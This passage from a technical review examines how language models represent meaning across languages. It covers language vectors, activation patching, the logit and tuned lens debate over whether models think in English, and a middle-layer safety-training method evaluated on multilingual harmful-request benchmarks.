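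*Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* found a similar arrangement at layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Using FLORES-200 sentences, it subtracted the mean hidden state for English from the mean for each of 19 other languages. The vectors for Hindi and Urdu were closest, with a cosine distance of 0.024, followed by Catalan and Galician at 0.027. Neither script nor language family alone determines the arrangement, since Hindi and Urdu have different scripts, and Arabic, Thai, Swahili and Vietnamese formed a group despite belonging to different families. The order of these distances is more reliable than their size, because subtracting the same English mean from every language makes all the vectors look more alike.

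Swapping the vectors gives some evidence that they are specific to a language. The researchers gave the model worked examples in English and a maths question in another language, then added a language vector to the prompt's hidden states. Average accuracy was 61.0 percent without a vector, 65.9 percent with the vector for the question's language, 63.6 percent with that of the nearest language and 62.1 percent with that of the farthest. A random vector gave 62.4 percent, so about 1.4 points of the 4.9-point improvement probably have nothing to do with language.

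### Removing language from search embeddings

Multilingual search is a natural way to score how well a model captures content, because a good system should find relevant passages in any language. *LANGSAE EDITING* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested multilingual-e5-large, which turns queries and passages into vectors for comparison, on a collection with 488 passages in each of ten languages. For Chinese queries, 97.7 percent of the irrelevant passages among the top 20 results were in Chinese, which suggests that the vectors matched on language instead of content.

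To remove language, Kim and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each vector as a combination of features from a large set and then rebuilds the vector from them. They zeroed the features that were active in at least 99.9 percent of the texts in a language and rebuilt the vectors. The Chinese share of irrelevant results fell to 40.4 percent. The ranking of relevant passages also improved, as measured by nDCG, which is 1 for a perfect ranking.

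| Treatment | Ten languages (Belebele) | Six languages (XQuAD) |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 0.536 | 0.714 |
| Removing the top principal components | 0.539 | 0.716 |
| Rebuilding without removing features | 0.541 | 0.720 |
| Removing language features | 0.653 | 0.861 |

The first two controls barely changed the ranking, so the gain must come from removing the language features. The languages also mixed more on t-SNE maps after the removal, and here the ranking scores show that content survived. However, the benefit varied by query language. On the ten-language test, the score for Chinese queries rose from 0.34 to 0.69, while the score for Russian queries stayed at about 0.27. Kim and colleagues' main comparison also leaves out the obvious alternative of subtracting each language's mean. That method is far simpler and needs the same language labels, so it remains unclear whether the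 autoencoder is worth the effort.

Lin and colleagues also remove language directions to improve text embeddings, but they do so while the model is still processing the text. At every layer from a chosen starting point to the output, they replace the last token's hidden state h, written as a row, with h − (hB)Bᵀ, where the columns of B are the language directions at that layer. Repeating this at each layer should keep later layers from restoring the language differences.

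### Where the additive picture fails

The additive equation has no term for what related languages share. A feature common to Spanish and Portuguese but absent from Hindi goes into the remainder, and subtracting language means does not remove it. Spanish and Portuguese translations can therefore stay closer to each other than to the Hindi version after centring. The content part also depends on which languages are included, because it is an average over all of them. If most are Indo-European, the supposedly universal content part is biased towards features of that family.

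Related languages are also harder to tell apart. Marinov and colleagues found a weaker direction for Dutch–Swedish than for English–French. If the difference between two languages is small, error makes up a larger share of the estimated direction, so removing that direction is more likely to remove something other than the language difference.

Some content has no stable translation. After removing three dominant components, Mathewson measured the average cosine between translations of each concept and found values from 0.91 for "night" to 0.12 for "louse". Words for people averaged 0.77 and pronouns only 0.45. Languages divide up pronouns differently. For example, some have separate words for "we" depending on whether it includes the listener. English words such as "bark" and "lie" have several meanings, so their translations may not refer to the same concept. In these cases the content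 part is an average of different meanings, and we can learn little about the model from a large remainder.

The remainder also has structure that a single shift per language cannot remove. Mathewson subtracted the language and content parts and compared the remainders for pairs of words. For "man" and "woman" in the same language, the remainders had an average cosine of 0.35. The average was 0.17 across 15 related pairs and about zero for unrelated pairs. Languages seem to shift related words together, so removing these differences would take separate shifts for different areas of meaning.

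Languages can also differ in spread, which centring does not remove. Suppose that, after centring, photosynthesis and cooking are at +3 and −3 in Hindi but at +1 and −1 in a language the model handles less well. The second language's photosynthesis sentence is then 2 away from both its Hindi translation and its own cooking sentence, so a nearest-neighbour test ends in a tie. A linear probe could not identify the language from these vectors, but a probe that measured their length could. Dividing each language's vectors by their standard deviation would fix this example, but it would not help with directions that carry information in one language and almost none in another. Chang and colleagues suggest that such directions are why shifting and projecting together worked better than shifting alone.

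Grammar causes further differences that vary from token to token. Yamamoto and colleagues compare "I like dogs" with the Japanese "Watashi wa inu ga suki desu", which has a different word order and two particles, "wa" and "ga", with no English counterpart. Averaging over a sentence hides such differences without removing them. Their method first separates the language component and then matches tokens between the two sentences, leaving tokens without a clear counterpart mostly unchanged.

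A direction that looks the same in every language may not have the same function in each. Chang and colleagues warn that vectors from two languages can have identical distributions along an axis while later layers extract different features from it. Centring and projecting can't reveal this difference because it lies in how the model processes the vectors. To detect it, researchers have to change the hidden states and observe the output.

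## Testing whether the model uses the shared representation

Experiments that change a model's hidden states as it runs give good evidence that several models use a shared representation of concepts when they translate single words. There is less evidence that they do so for longer, more complicated text.

### Why close vectors are not enough

Suppose a model's hidden states had only two coordinates:

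| Sentence | Vector |
|---|---|
| Hindi, photosynthesis | (3, 1) |
| Hindi, cooking | (−3, −1) |
| Japanese, photosynthesis | (3, −1) |
| Japanese, cooking | (−3, 1) |

Translations are 2 apart, while the two sentences in each language are about 6.3 apart. Content accounts for 90 percent of the variance, and every sentence's nearest neighbour is its translation. But if the later layers use only the second coordinate, which is positive for photosynthesis in Hindi and negative for photosynthesis in Japanese, the model handles the two languages separately, and the closeness of translations has no effect on what it writes.

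Copying the Hindi photosynthesis vector into a run on Japanese text would show which coordinate the later layers use. If they use the first, the model continues in Japanese about photosynthesis. If they use the second, it continues about cooking.

In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) also warn that their own similarity results could be a "vestigial byproduct" of training with no effect on the model's behaviour.

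Researchers can remove part of a hidden state to test whether the model needs it for a task, or replace that part to test what information the later layers get from it. A drop in accuracy after removal is hard to interpret because the altered vector may be unlike anything the later layers normally receive, as it was when researchers set massive activations to zero. A replacement gives much stronger evidence if it makes the model produce the specific word the researchers predicted.

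### Moving a concept from one prompt to another

Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another. Dumas and colleagues used it on word translation in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. One of their examples works like this:

1. The source prompt lists five German words with their Italian translations, then gives the German word for "book" and stops where the Italian word should begin.
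2. The target prompt does the same from French to Chinese, ending with the French word for "lemon".
3. The researchers run the model on the source prompt and save the last token's hidden state after layer j.
4. They run the model on the target prompt, overwrite the last token's hidden state after layer j with the saved one, and let the remaining layers finish.
5. They record the probability of four answers: "book" and "lemon", each in Italian and in Chinese.

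They repeated this at every layer for 200 pairs of prompts. The most likely answer depended on the layer:

| Layer of the replacement | Concept in the answer | Language of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | lemon | Chinese |
| 12–16 | lemon | Italian |
| 17–31 | book | Italian |

Up to layer 11, the last token's hidden state contains nothing specific to the translation, so replacing it doesn't affect the answer. By layer 12, it encodes the output language, Italian, but not yet the concept. The later layers still take the concept from the French word in the target prompt, so the model answers "limone". From about layer 17, the hidden state also contains the concept, and the answer becomes "libro".

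The model therefore determines the output language before the concept, at least in this task. The two steps overlapped more in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B. Dumas and colleagues cite a study of factual recall that found the opposite order.

The earlier replacements changed either the language alone or the language and the concept together. To change only the concept, the researchers patched a different token. They replaced the hidden state of the French word's last token with that of the German word's last token, at layer j and every later layer. They did not change the hidden states at the end of the prompt, where the model determines the output language.

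The model now output the Chinese word for "book" when the replacement began at layer 15 or earlier. After layer 15, the end of the prompt already encoded the concept from the French word. The source prompt contained no Chinese, so the output language must have come from the target prompt and the concept from the source.

### Averaging a concept over languages

This result has two possible explanations. The German word's hidden state may contain a concept that the model can express in any language. Or it may contain a specifically German meaning, which the model converts with a separate procedure for translating German into Chinese.

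To distinguish the two hypotheses, Dumas and colleagues averaged the hidden states for one concept over five prompts with different pairs of languages. If a hidden state is the sum of a concept part and a language part, averaging leaves the concept part unchanged and mixes only the language parts. If meaning and language are entangled, the average is a mixture of five different words, and a procedure for translating German should work poorly on it.

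The average worked better than the hidden state from a single language pair. The same was true in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B. Averaging over five sets of example words from the same language pair did not help, so the gain came from combining languages.

However, the choice of languages weakens the main experiment. The source words in the averaged prompts were in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and the expected answer was in Chinese. One fifth of the average therefore came from the word that counted as correct, and a model that entangles meaning with language might have used it.

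Another of their experiments avoids this problem. They inserted averaged hidden states into a prompt that asks for a definition and had the model write a full answer. Its definitions matched reference definitions about as well as, or slightly better than, those it wrote when given the word itself. The averaged prompts excluded English when the definition was in English, and French when it was in French. This is stronger evidence for shared concepts than the translation result, and it covers outputs longer than a single word.

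All the concepts were simple, and most were things one can draw. Dumas and colleagues did not test words without a ready translation, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

### The same test during training

In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) repeated the averaging test on 26 checkpoints (saved stages of training) of EuroLLM-1.7B, a model trained mainly on European languages. They used 256 pairs of noun concepts, including abstract ones. They required the whole word to be correct, because "organizer" can be mistaken for "organ" if only the first token is checked.

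Their averages left out English and both languages of the target prompt. For a French-to-English prompt, they averaged over 42 language pairs drawn from seven other languages. This removes most of the overlap between the averaged languages and the expected answer. But when the answer was in Mandarin, the average still included Cantonese, and nouns are often written with the same characters in both. The overlap therefore affects the results for English and Russian less than those for Chinese.

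For most language pairs, inserting the averaged concept produced the right word at least as often as asking for an ordinary translation. This held across the checkpoints, including the first, taken after about 48 billion of 4 trillion training tokens. Körner and colleagues conclude that a shared concept space appears early in training. However, ordinary translation was easy to match at first, because the early model often copied the input word instead of translating it.

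The output language mattered more than the input language. The gain over ordinary translation was largest for English, smaller for Chinese and smallest for Russian. This fits the patching method, which replaces the concept the model would have extracted from the input word but still relies on the model to express the replacement in the output language. Patching failed more often for rare concepts, and for the rarest words in French and Spanish, ordinary translation into English worked better than inserting the average.

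Native speakers also examined the answers and found that some gains had little to do with better translation. The French "avocat" means both "attorney" and "avocado". EuroLLM translated it as "avocado" on its own and as "attorney" with the averaged vector, probably because the other languages have separate words for each meaning. The model also copied the French "tour" unchanged into English, but produced "tower" with the averaged vector. Similar effects may explain part of the improvement that Dumas and colleagues found, although the picturable nouns they used are less likely to be ambiguous.

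In the last tenth of training, EuroLLM's developers switched to parallel text that connects many languages directly instead of mostly through English. Translation improved, especially for languages with little training data, and patching produced more exact answers. Körner and colleagues credit the new parallel text. But the share of high-quality text rose from 9 to 34.4 percent at the same time, so the cause is uncertain. In the English-Finnish models described earlier, adding parallel text made no visible difference.

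The test also worked on later checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, whose English training data contains other languages only by accident. It worked less well on them than on EuroLLM or on Apertus 8B, which was trained on text in 1,811 languages.

### Steering one kind of input with another

Wu and colleagues tested whether English words could influence a model while it processed other languages, arithmetic, code or images. They call the shared space a "semantic hub", after a theory that one region of the brain combines meanings from different senses.

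For the language test, they took the difference between Llama-3's hidden states for "Good" and "Bad" and added it while the model continued 1,000 Spanish and 1,000 Chinese texts. They did the same with the Spanish and Chinese words for "good" and "bad". A separate model scored how positive the continuations were:

| Text and intended change | No steering | Words in the same language | English words |
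|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, more negative | 0.143 | 0.125 | 0.139 |
| Spanish, more positive | 0.143 | 0.175 | 0.159 |
| Chinese, more negative | 0.178 | 0.152 | 0.161 |
| Chinese, more positive | 0.178 | 0.153 | 0.179 |

Wu and colleagues describe steering across languages as "consistently successful". The English words moved the score in the intended direction every time, but only by 0.001 to 0.017. The standard deviation over ten random seeds was between 0.022 and 0.040, so the effect may be little more than noise. The Chinese words did not make Chinese text more positive. The steering method seems weak in this experiment, so the results are poor evidence for or against a shared representation.

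The effect was much larger in arithmetic. The researchers gave the model the start of "4=1+3" and added a vector made from the English words "three" and "two" so that it would write "2" instead of "3". They counted a success only if the model then corrected the sum by adding "+1", giving "4=1+2+1". With the vector at its most effective strength, this happened in more than 90 percent of 846 sums.

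Number words and numerals must therefore share directions that affect the output. Wu and colleagues also treat the "+1" as a sign that the change affected the model's reasoning. A simpler explanation is that once the model has written "2", it adds "+1" because the sum is incomplete. The intervention came late, at layer 25 of 32 in Llama-3 and layer 30 of 32 in Llama-2, so it provides little evidence about the middle layers, where translations are closest.

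A test with images has a better control, a second colour that is left unchanged. Wu and colleagues showed the model Chameleon a picture with two colours and replaced the hidden states for one of them with a vector made from the English name of a third. At the best layer, the model then named both the new colour and the unchanged one in over 80 percent of 48 cases. If the vector had only made the model more likely to say the new colour's name, its answers about the unchanged colour should have become less accurate.

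### Following features through the layers

Patching a whole hidden state changes everything in it at once. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye et al., 2025) splits the computation into smaller parts. A cross-layer transcoder is a second network trained to reproduce the outputs of the model's feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. It uses a large set of features, few of which are active at once. Each feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones, so researchers can trace how one feature affects another.

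They trained 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20 and 90 percent of the text. For each feature f, they calculated the share p_l of its activity that fell in language l, and scored how evenly the activity was spread:

H(f) = −Σ p_l log p_l / log 5

A feature active in only one language scores 0, and one equally active in all five scores 1. A feature equally active in just two languages scores 0.43.

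The average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the output, whatever the share of English. Another model, trained on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese and no English, had the same pattern, peaking at layers 5 and 6. This is good evidence that models can develop shared features without English. But it is not evidence that they use them, because the score measures only when features are active, and even a feature for commas would score highly.

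Harrasse and colleagues overstate their case when they call the shared space a "fundamental architectural property". Their 4-layer models had similar scores at every layer, and they report elsewhere that the training mixture partly drives the sharing.

They also traced which features contributed most to particular predictions. For prompts such as an unfinished sentence about the four seasons, the contributing features in the middle layers formed clusters that were active in several languages. This comes closer to showing that the model uses the shared representation, but the contributions are estimates and the examples were selected.

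To test language directly, they switched off one language's features in the late layers and added those of another, taken from a translated prompt. The word in the new language rose substantially in the model's ranking, but making it the top answer usually took further changes or a search for how strongly to apply the change. These late features clearly affect the output language, but they don't control it alone.

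Harrasse and colleagues found the same rise and fall in Llama 3.2 1B. Martins and Dunn studied the same model and concluded that language organises its hidden states throughout. These findings are compatible, because language can separate the sentence vectors at every layer even if many features in the middle layers are active in several languages.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kind of tracing to a much larger model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to Anthropic's summary of the multilingual experiment, its researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in different languages. Each time, the same core features for smallness and for opposites became active and activated a concept of largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. The sharing also increased with scale, as Claude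 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice as large a proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did.

The researchers then swapped individual parts of this computation. According to a review of the study, also titled *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they could replace the request for an opposite with one for a synonym, replace "small" with "hot", or change the output language. The model's answers changed accordingly, so the operation, the concept and the language are at least partly separable. However, the review notes that a swap could require about four times the usual activation. The swaps therefore show that the features can determine the answer when amplified, but not that they do so at their normal strength.

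### A shared subspace without shared meanings

Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, found that two languages can depend on the same directions even when their translations have unrelated vectors. They trained small one-layer models on arithmetic modulo 113, where counting starts again at 0 after 112, in two artificial languages with no tokens in common. Both languages described the same numbers, but no example connected a number in one language to the same number in the other.

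For each language, the researchers averaged the hidden states at the equals sign over all problems with the same answer, which gave 113 averages. The eight directions along which these averages varied most formed the language's answer subspace. The researchers then tested one language after projecting the other language's eight directions out of its hidden states, leaving the mean of those states unchanged. The table gives averages over 20 models for each kind of training.

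| Operations in training | Cosine between matching numbers | Drop in addition accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.015 | 98.9 points |
| Addition and subtraction | 0.039 | 93.5 points |
| Addition and the larger of two numbers | 0.843 | 97.9 points |

In the models trained only on addition, removing the other language's subspace left almost no ability to add. Removing a subspace from a separately trained model lowered performance by 0.1 points, so the damage was specific to directions the two languages shared. Yet the vectors for the same number in the two languages were almost at right angles. When the researchers read an answer from one language with the output vocabulary of the other, it was correct 1.1 percent of the time, against 0.9 percent by chance.

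Addition does not determine which number is which. Doubling every number modulo 113 keeps every sum true, so 1 + 3 = 4 becomes 2 + 6 = 8. A model can therefore give 4 in one language the same position as 8 in the other and still add perfectly in both. There are 12,656 such relabellings.

Other operations rule out some relabellings. Subtraction fixes the position of 0, because any number minus itself is 0, but it doesn't fix the positions of the other numbers. In the models that learned addition and subtraction, the cosine was 0.792 for 0 but averaged only 0.032 over the other numbers. Finding the larger of two numbers rules out every relabelling. For instance, 60 is larger than 50, but doubling turns 50 into 100 and 60 into 7, which reverses their order.

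This alignment affected how well a classifier transferred between languages. Riemenschneider and Frank trained a classifier in one language to detect whether a sum was 1, then tested it in the other. Its accuracy was 49 percent, no better than guessing, when the model had learned only addition, and 77 percent when the model had also learned to find the larger number.

A removal experiment in a real language model could give the same misleading impression. If deleting a set of directions harms both Hindi and Japanese, both languages use those directions, but perhaps for different meanings. Moving a concept between languages is the better test because it can reveal this difference. In the addition models, it would produce the wrong number. The models that Dumas and colleagues studied passed this test for simple nouns. Real text also contains shared names and numerals, and far more relations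 between things than addition does, so real models have many more ways to align their concepts.

### Safety training at a middle layer

If harmful requests produce similar hidden states in every language, safety training in a few languages should carry over to the others. Yang and colleagues tested this with a method called LASA. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gap between the content and language silhouette scores was largest at layer 14 of 32. They trained a small classifier to recognise harmful requests from that layer's hidden states, then trained the model to respond using the classifier's prediction as an additional input.

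All the training data were in English, Chinese and Korean. The tests used harmful requests in ten languages from the MultiJail and HarmBench collections. LASA reduced the average attack success rate, the share of these requests that receive an unsafe answer, from 24.7 to 2.8 percent.

Much of this reduction comes from ordinary safety training, which also works without the classifier. The strongest alternative, KTO, learns from answers marked as good or bad and reached 4.4 percent with the same three training languages. LASA's training stage is a version of KTO, so the 1.6-point difference between the two is a better measure of what the middle layer adds.

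The advantage is larger in Swahili, which was not in the training data:

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Average, ten languages | Swahili, MultiJail | Swahili, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 24.7% | 46% | 58% |
| KTO | 4.4% | 19% | 25% |
| LASA | 2.8% | 8% | 16% |

Results were mixed for Bengali, which was also absent from the training data. LASA did better than KTO on MultiJail (5 percent against 9) but slightly worse on HarmBench (17 percent against 15). The published rates mostly move in steps of one point, which suggests about 100 requests per language, so differences this small could be chance. The difference in Swahili for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was too large to be chance, with rates of 57 and 73 percent under KTO and 13 and 25 percent under LASA.

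The classifier also helped when Yang and colleagues replaced KTO with other training methods. With plain fine-tuning on safe answers, adding the classifier lowered Llama's average rate from 8.5 percent to 4.0 percent. LASA is less effective when the harmful meaning is only implied. On requests written as loosely related emoji, its rate was 11 percent, compared with 4 percent for ORPO, a competing method.

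In LASA, a classifier reads the middle layer, and when it detects a harmful request, the system passes the model a written warning that it should refuse. The Swahili results therefore show that harmfulness can be recovered across languages from that layer, but they do not show that the model itself uses the shared representation. Because the model responds to the warning, the same results would be possible even if its later layers ignored the information.

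Yang and colleagues tested only four other layers, two near the input of Llama and two near the output. Results got worse towards both ends, and a classifier on the final layer gave an average rate of 8.0 percent, worse than KTO alone. This supports choosing a middle layer, but it does not show that the silhouette scores found the best one, because layers 10 or 18 might have worked as well as layer 14. In the seven models they examined, the chosen layer was between 44 and 68 percent of the way through. Training the classifier at every layer in that range, and comparing the Swahili results with the silhouette gap, would show whether the scores are a better guide than picking the middle layer.

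## Testing whether the shared representation is closer to English

Translations could mix in a plot because all the languages converge on a neutral point between them or because the others move to where English already was, and the plot doesn't show which. Researchers have tried to distinguish these possibilities by measuring distances between hidden states and by decoding hidden states into words. The two methods often give conflicting results for the same hidden states, and the best-known evidence that the shared representation is closer to English comes from decoding.

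### Distances and decoded words

Geometric tests compare hidden states across languages. Researchers can measure how far each language's mean hidden state lies from the common centre, or identify which language's cluster a hidden state falls into, as Shani and Basirat's mixture measure does.

Decoding tests use the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It treats a middle layer's hidden state h as if it came from the last layer. If u_t is the output vector of token t, the lens gives that token the probability:

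p(t) = exp(u_t · norm(h)) / Σ_s exp(u_s · norm(h))

Here norm is the model's final normalisation, and the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. Middle layers may arrange information differently from the last layer, so the tuned lens first applies a correction, A_j h + b_j. Researchers train a separate matrix A_j and vector b_j for each layer j so that the corrected state gives the model's final prediction.

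### English words inside Llama 2

The debate began with Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?* They studied three sizes of Llama 2, whose training text was 89.7 percent English and 0.13 percent Chinese. In one task, the prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, and the model had to translate the French word for "flower". In the others, the model repeated a word or filled a gap in a sentence. The researchers chose 139 single-token Chinese words with single-token English translations, so they could read the probabilities of both words directly from the lens.

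In the translation and gap-filling tasks, neither word had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word then rose sharply, and the Chinese word overtook it near the end. For translation in the 70-billion-parameter model, the researchers describe three phases:

| Layers | Uncertainty about the next token | Token energy | Most likely language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | 14 bits | about 20% | none |
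| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises to 30% | Chinese |

A uniform guess over the 32,000 tokens would have an uncertainty of about 15 bits, so the lens shows almost nothing in the first phase. Token energy E measures how closely a hidden state aligns with the output vectors:

E² = average cos²(h, u_t) / average cos²(u_s, u_t)

The numerator is an average over all tokens, and the denominator is an average over all pairs of tokens. An energy of 20 percent means that the average squared cosine between the hidden state and the output vectors is only 4 percent of the average among the output vectors themselves. Most of the hidden state in the English phase therefore has little to do with choosing the next word.

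For this reason, Wendler and colleagues propose that Llama 2's middle layers work in a "concept space" that lies closer to English output vectors than to those of other languages, rather than concluding that the model translates everything into English.

They also drew a two-dimensional map in which hidden states from German-to-Chinese translation pass through a cluster of English words before reaching the Chinese ones. But they calculated the distances between hidden states and words from logit-lens probabilities, so the map illustrates the decoding result and adds no independent geometric evidence.

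In the repetition task, English had a smaller lead in languages with more single-token words. All the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55 percent of the French, 43 percent of the German and 13 percent of the Russian. Wendler and colleagues suggest that splitting words into pieces forces the model through an English-biased space. The pattern could also be a measurement effect, because the first piece of a Russian word may be shared by many other words and match the concept poorly.

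### Models trained on more Japanese or Chinese

In *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) repeated the three tasks with 166 sets of translated words and three 13-billion-parameter models. One of them, Swallow, is a version of Llama 2 with further training, mostly on Japanese.

| Model | English in training | Japanese in training | Decoded from the middle layers when the answer is Japanese |
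|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 89.7% | 0.1% | English |
| Swallow (further training only) | 10% | 90% | English and Japanese |
| LLM-jp | 50% | 50% | mainly Japanese |

Comparing Llama 2 with Swallow is especially useful because Swallow was developed from Llama 2. The comparison shows that the language of the decoded words depends on the training text. Harrasse and colleagues found features shared across languages in a model trained without English, so a shared representation does not require English.

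In LLM-jp's middle layers, English words were more likely than Japanese ones when the model had to produce French, but less likely when it had to produce Chinese. Zhong and colleagues infer that the model uses whichever of its main languages is closer to the target language. However, these language pairs also share spellings. Their example, "principle", is "principe" in French, and the Japanese and Chinese words begin with the same character. Some of the effect may come from these shared word beginnings.

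Evidence from Chinese-trained models is more limited. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applied the logit lens to the first token of written reasoning. On English science questions, Qwen-3 shifted towards English tokens at an earlier layer than Swallow or a model that reasons in Japanese did. But the questions were in English, and the method could not distinguish Chinese tokens from Japanese ones, so the result does not show which language Qwen-3 would shift towards when neither the question nor the answer is in English.

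### The case for reasoning in English

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue that models make key decisions in a representation closest to English. They had four models write 720 sentences each and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the logit lens. In the Mandarin sentences, the English equivalent appeared for 71 percent of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69 percent in Mixtral-8x22B, 55 percent in Llama-3.1-70B and 41 percent in Aya-23-35B, the most multilingual of the four.

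Nouns and verbs appeared in English more often than articles and prepositions did. This also fits a language-neutral concept space, because the French "du" doesn't express a concept that an English word could convey. Schut and colleagues cite Wendler and colleagues' results as evidence for a language-neutral space, although both groups saw English words in the middle layers.

They also steered the models towards topics such as animals by adding a vector to the hidden states. Vectors made from English sentences worked best, even when the output was in another language. Schut and colleagues reason that vectors from every language should work about equally well in a universal space. But even in such a space, English vectors could work better because the models are best at English and represent its words more consistently. A vector for the same shared concept would be weaker if it were estimated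 from noisier Dutch hidden states.

The last experiment mixed the hidden states for "capital of Canada" in two languages. The models still answered about as accurately as before, which supports the view that a hidden state is the sum of a language part and a content part. Llama-3.1-70B was more likely to answer in English than in German, so its output seems biased towards English.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, question the assumption that models think in English, noting that models do better in other languages on some tasks. This counts against the idea that models work through English but doesn't rule it out, since the tasks may suit those languages for other reasons.

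### Both kinds of test on the same hidden states

In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) ran geometric and decoding tests on the same hidden states in up to 12 models and 27 languages. Most of the models have 7 to 9 billion parameters.

For the geometric test, the researchers used Shani and Basirat's method, with one cloud per language at each layer, and calculated how likely a hidden state was to belong to each cloud. For the decoding test, they used the logit lens or the tuned lens to generate short continuations from the middle layers, then classified the text with a language-identification program. One data set had 882 exam questions in ten languages other than English, and the researchers took hidden states from the middle of each question.

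The raw logit lens showed much more English than the clouds did, particularly in the third quarter of the models' layers. The difference was largest in moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1-8B. The clouds also showed languages mixing in earlier layers, whereas the decoded language generally changed much later. With the tuned lens, most of the probability moved to the language of the question.

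The results also varied with how multilingual a model was, which Bayazit and colleagues measured by its accuracy on exam questions in 44 languages:

| Model | Accuracy | Geometric result |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 27.7% | some states fall in the English cloud, others in other wrong clouds |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33.8% | states fit one cloud clearly at nearly every layer |
| Aya-23-8B | 40.1% | many states fall in the English cloud, but only for some layers |
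| Apertus-8B | 53.1% | states in a wrong cloud are almost never in the English one |

Decoding showed a simpler trend. When the models translated between two languages other than English, English words had a high probability in Llama 2, a lower one in Aya-23 and the lowest in Apertus. All three results come from one method, so disagreement between methods cannot explain the trend. But accuracy measures a model's ability rather than the share of English in its training text, so the cause could be better training in general.

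Bayazit and colleagues also followed OLMo-2 and Apertus through training, from about 210 billion to 4 trillion tokens. In Apertus, the results of both tests changed sharply between 20 and 40 percent of the way through. In OLMo-2, the clouds were distinct from the earliest checkpoint, but the decoded language took another 20 to 30 percent of training to settle. The two tests seldom gave the same language at any stage in either model. Subject matter and instruction tuning made little difference.

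The disagreement arises partly because the tests measure different things. The clouds show which language's text a hidden state resembles, while the lens shows which words the state would favour as output. A hidden state in the middle of a Turkish question can be typical of Turkish text and still decode into English.

The geometric test may also understate English in the early and middle layers. Bayazit and colleagues first kept only the principal components that held 98 percent of the variance. The same step discarded nearly all the language information in ten of Holmström and colleagues' models, and the massive activations in Llama 2 and Llama 3 mean it could have done so here. If it did, the test would favour English no more often than any other language. But this loss cannot explain the results in the later layers, where the clouds favoured the language of the question far more often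 than expected by chance.

### How a neutral hidden state can decode into English

Suppose a hidden state has one coordinate for the concept of a flower and one for language, negative for English and positive for Chinese. The English word's output vector is (1, −1), and the Chinese word's is (0.6, 1). The English word has the larger concept coordinate because the model saw it more often in training.

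A middle-layer hidden state of (10, 0) contains the concept but no preference for either language. The English word scores 10 and the Chinese word 6. The logit lens converts the difference of 4 into odds of e⁴, or about 55 to 1, so between the two words English gets 98 percent of the probability. If later layers add 3 to the language coordinate, the scores become 7 and 9, and Chinese gets 88 percent. The lens would show a switch from English to Chinese, although the hidden state never contained anything specifically English.

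The tuned lens has a different bias because it is trained to reproduce the model's final answer. If that answer is in Chinese, the lens can learn to turn an English-like state into a Chinese word. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because this would hide the evidence they were looking for.

The text used to train such a lens also affects its output. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) fitted separate lenses on English and Chinese text and applied them to the same hidden states of Ministral-3-8B. At one layer, the two lenses' most likely tokens differed on every prompt. For lenses fitted on different samples of the same language, they differed on at most 10 percent of prompts.

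He and colleagues then split the output vectors into features that related words share. At one layer, the same feature contributed most to both lenses' top tokens in up to 78 percent of prompts. The lenses could therefore decode the same concept into different languages, so the language of a decoded word does not establish the language of the computation.

Some evidence for English remains despite this objection. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) compared the logit lens with activation patching on the same prompts. In translation from English to Norwegian Nynorsk, the total probability of Latin-alphabet tokens rose from about half to 94 percent between layers 15 and 19. The probability of English function words peaked at 47 percent at layer 22 and fell to 3 percent by layer 33. For Russian output, the probability of Cyrillic tokens did not rise clearly until layer 24. Patching showed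 broadly the same order, so the early preference for English and the Latin alphabet also affects what the model writes.

*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that removing the vector for the current output language made two models revert from Chinese or Spanish to English. Steering the models towards English was also easier than steering them away from it. These results support the idea that the models output English by default, which could be true even if their concepts are language-neutral. In the flower example, the hidden state (10, 0) would produce English if the later layers did not add the Chinese part.

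A stronger test of whether a model translates through English would use distinctions that English lacks. French "tu" and "vous" correspond to German "du" and "Sie", but English has only "you". If a model converted French into English words before producing German, it would lose the distinction unless the context supplied it.

### What Ng's plots leave open

Ng argues that the shared representation is not "latent English". Qwen and GLM come from Chinese developers and, according to Ng, were trained mainly on Chinese text. If the dominant training language determined the shared representation, these models' representations should have been organised around Chinese. Ng instead found that all four models grouped sentences by topic in the middle layers.

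Finding that translations group together does not show which language the shared representation is closest to. A model centred on Chinese and one centred on English could both put all eight translations of a sentence in one group. When the first two axes show topics, the plot shows little about where the languages sit relative to each other.

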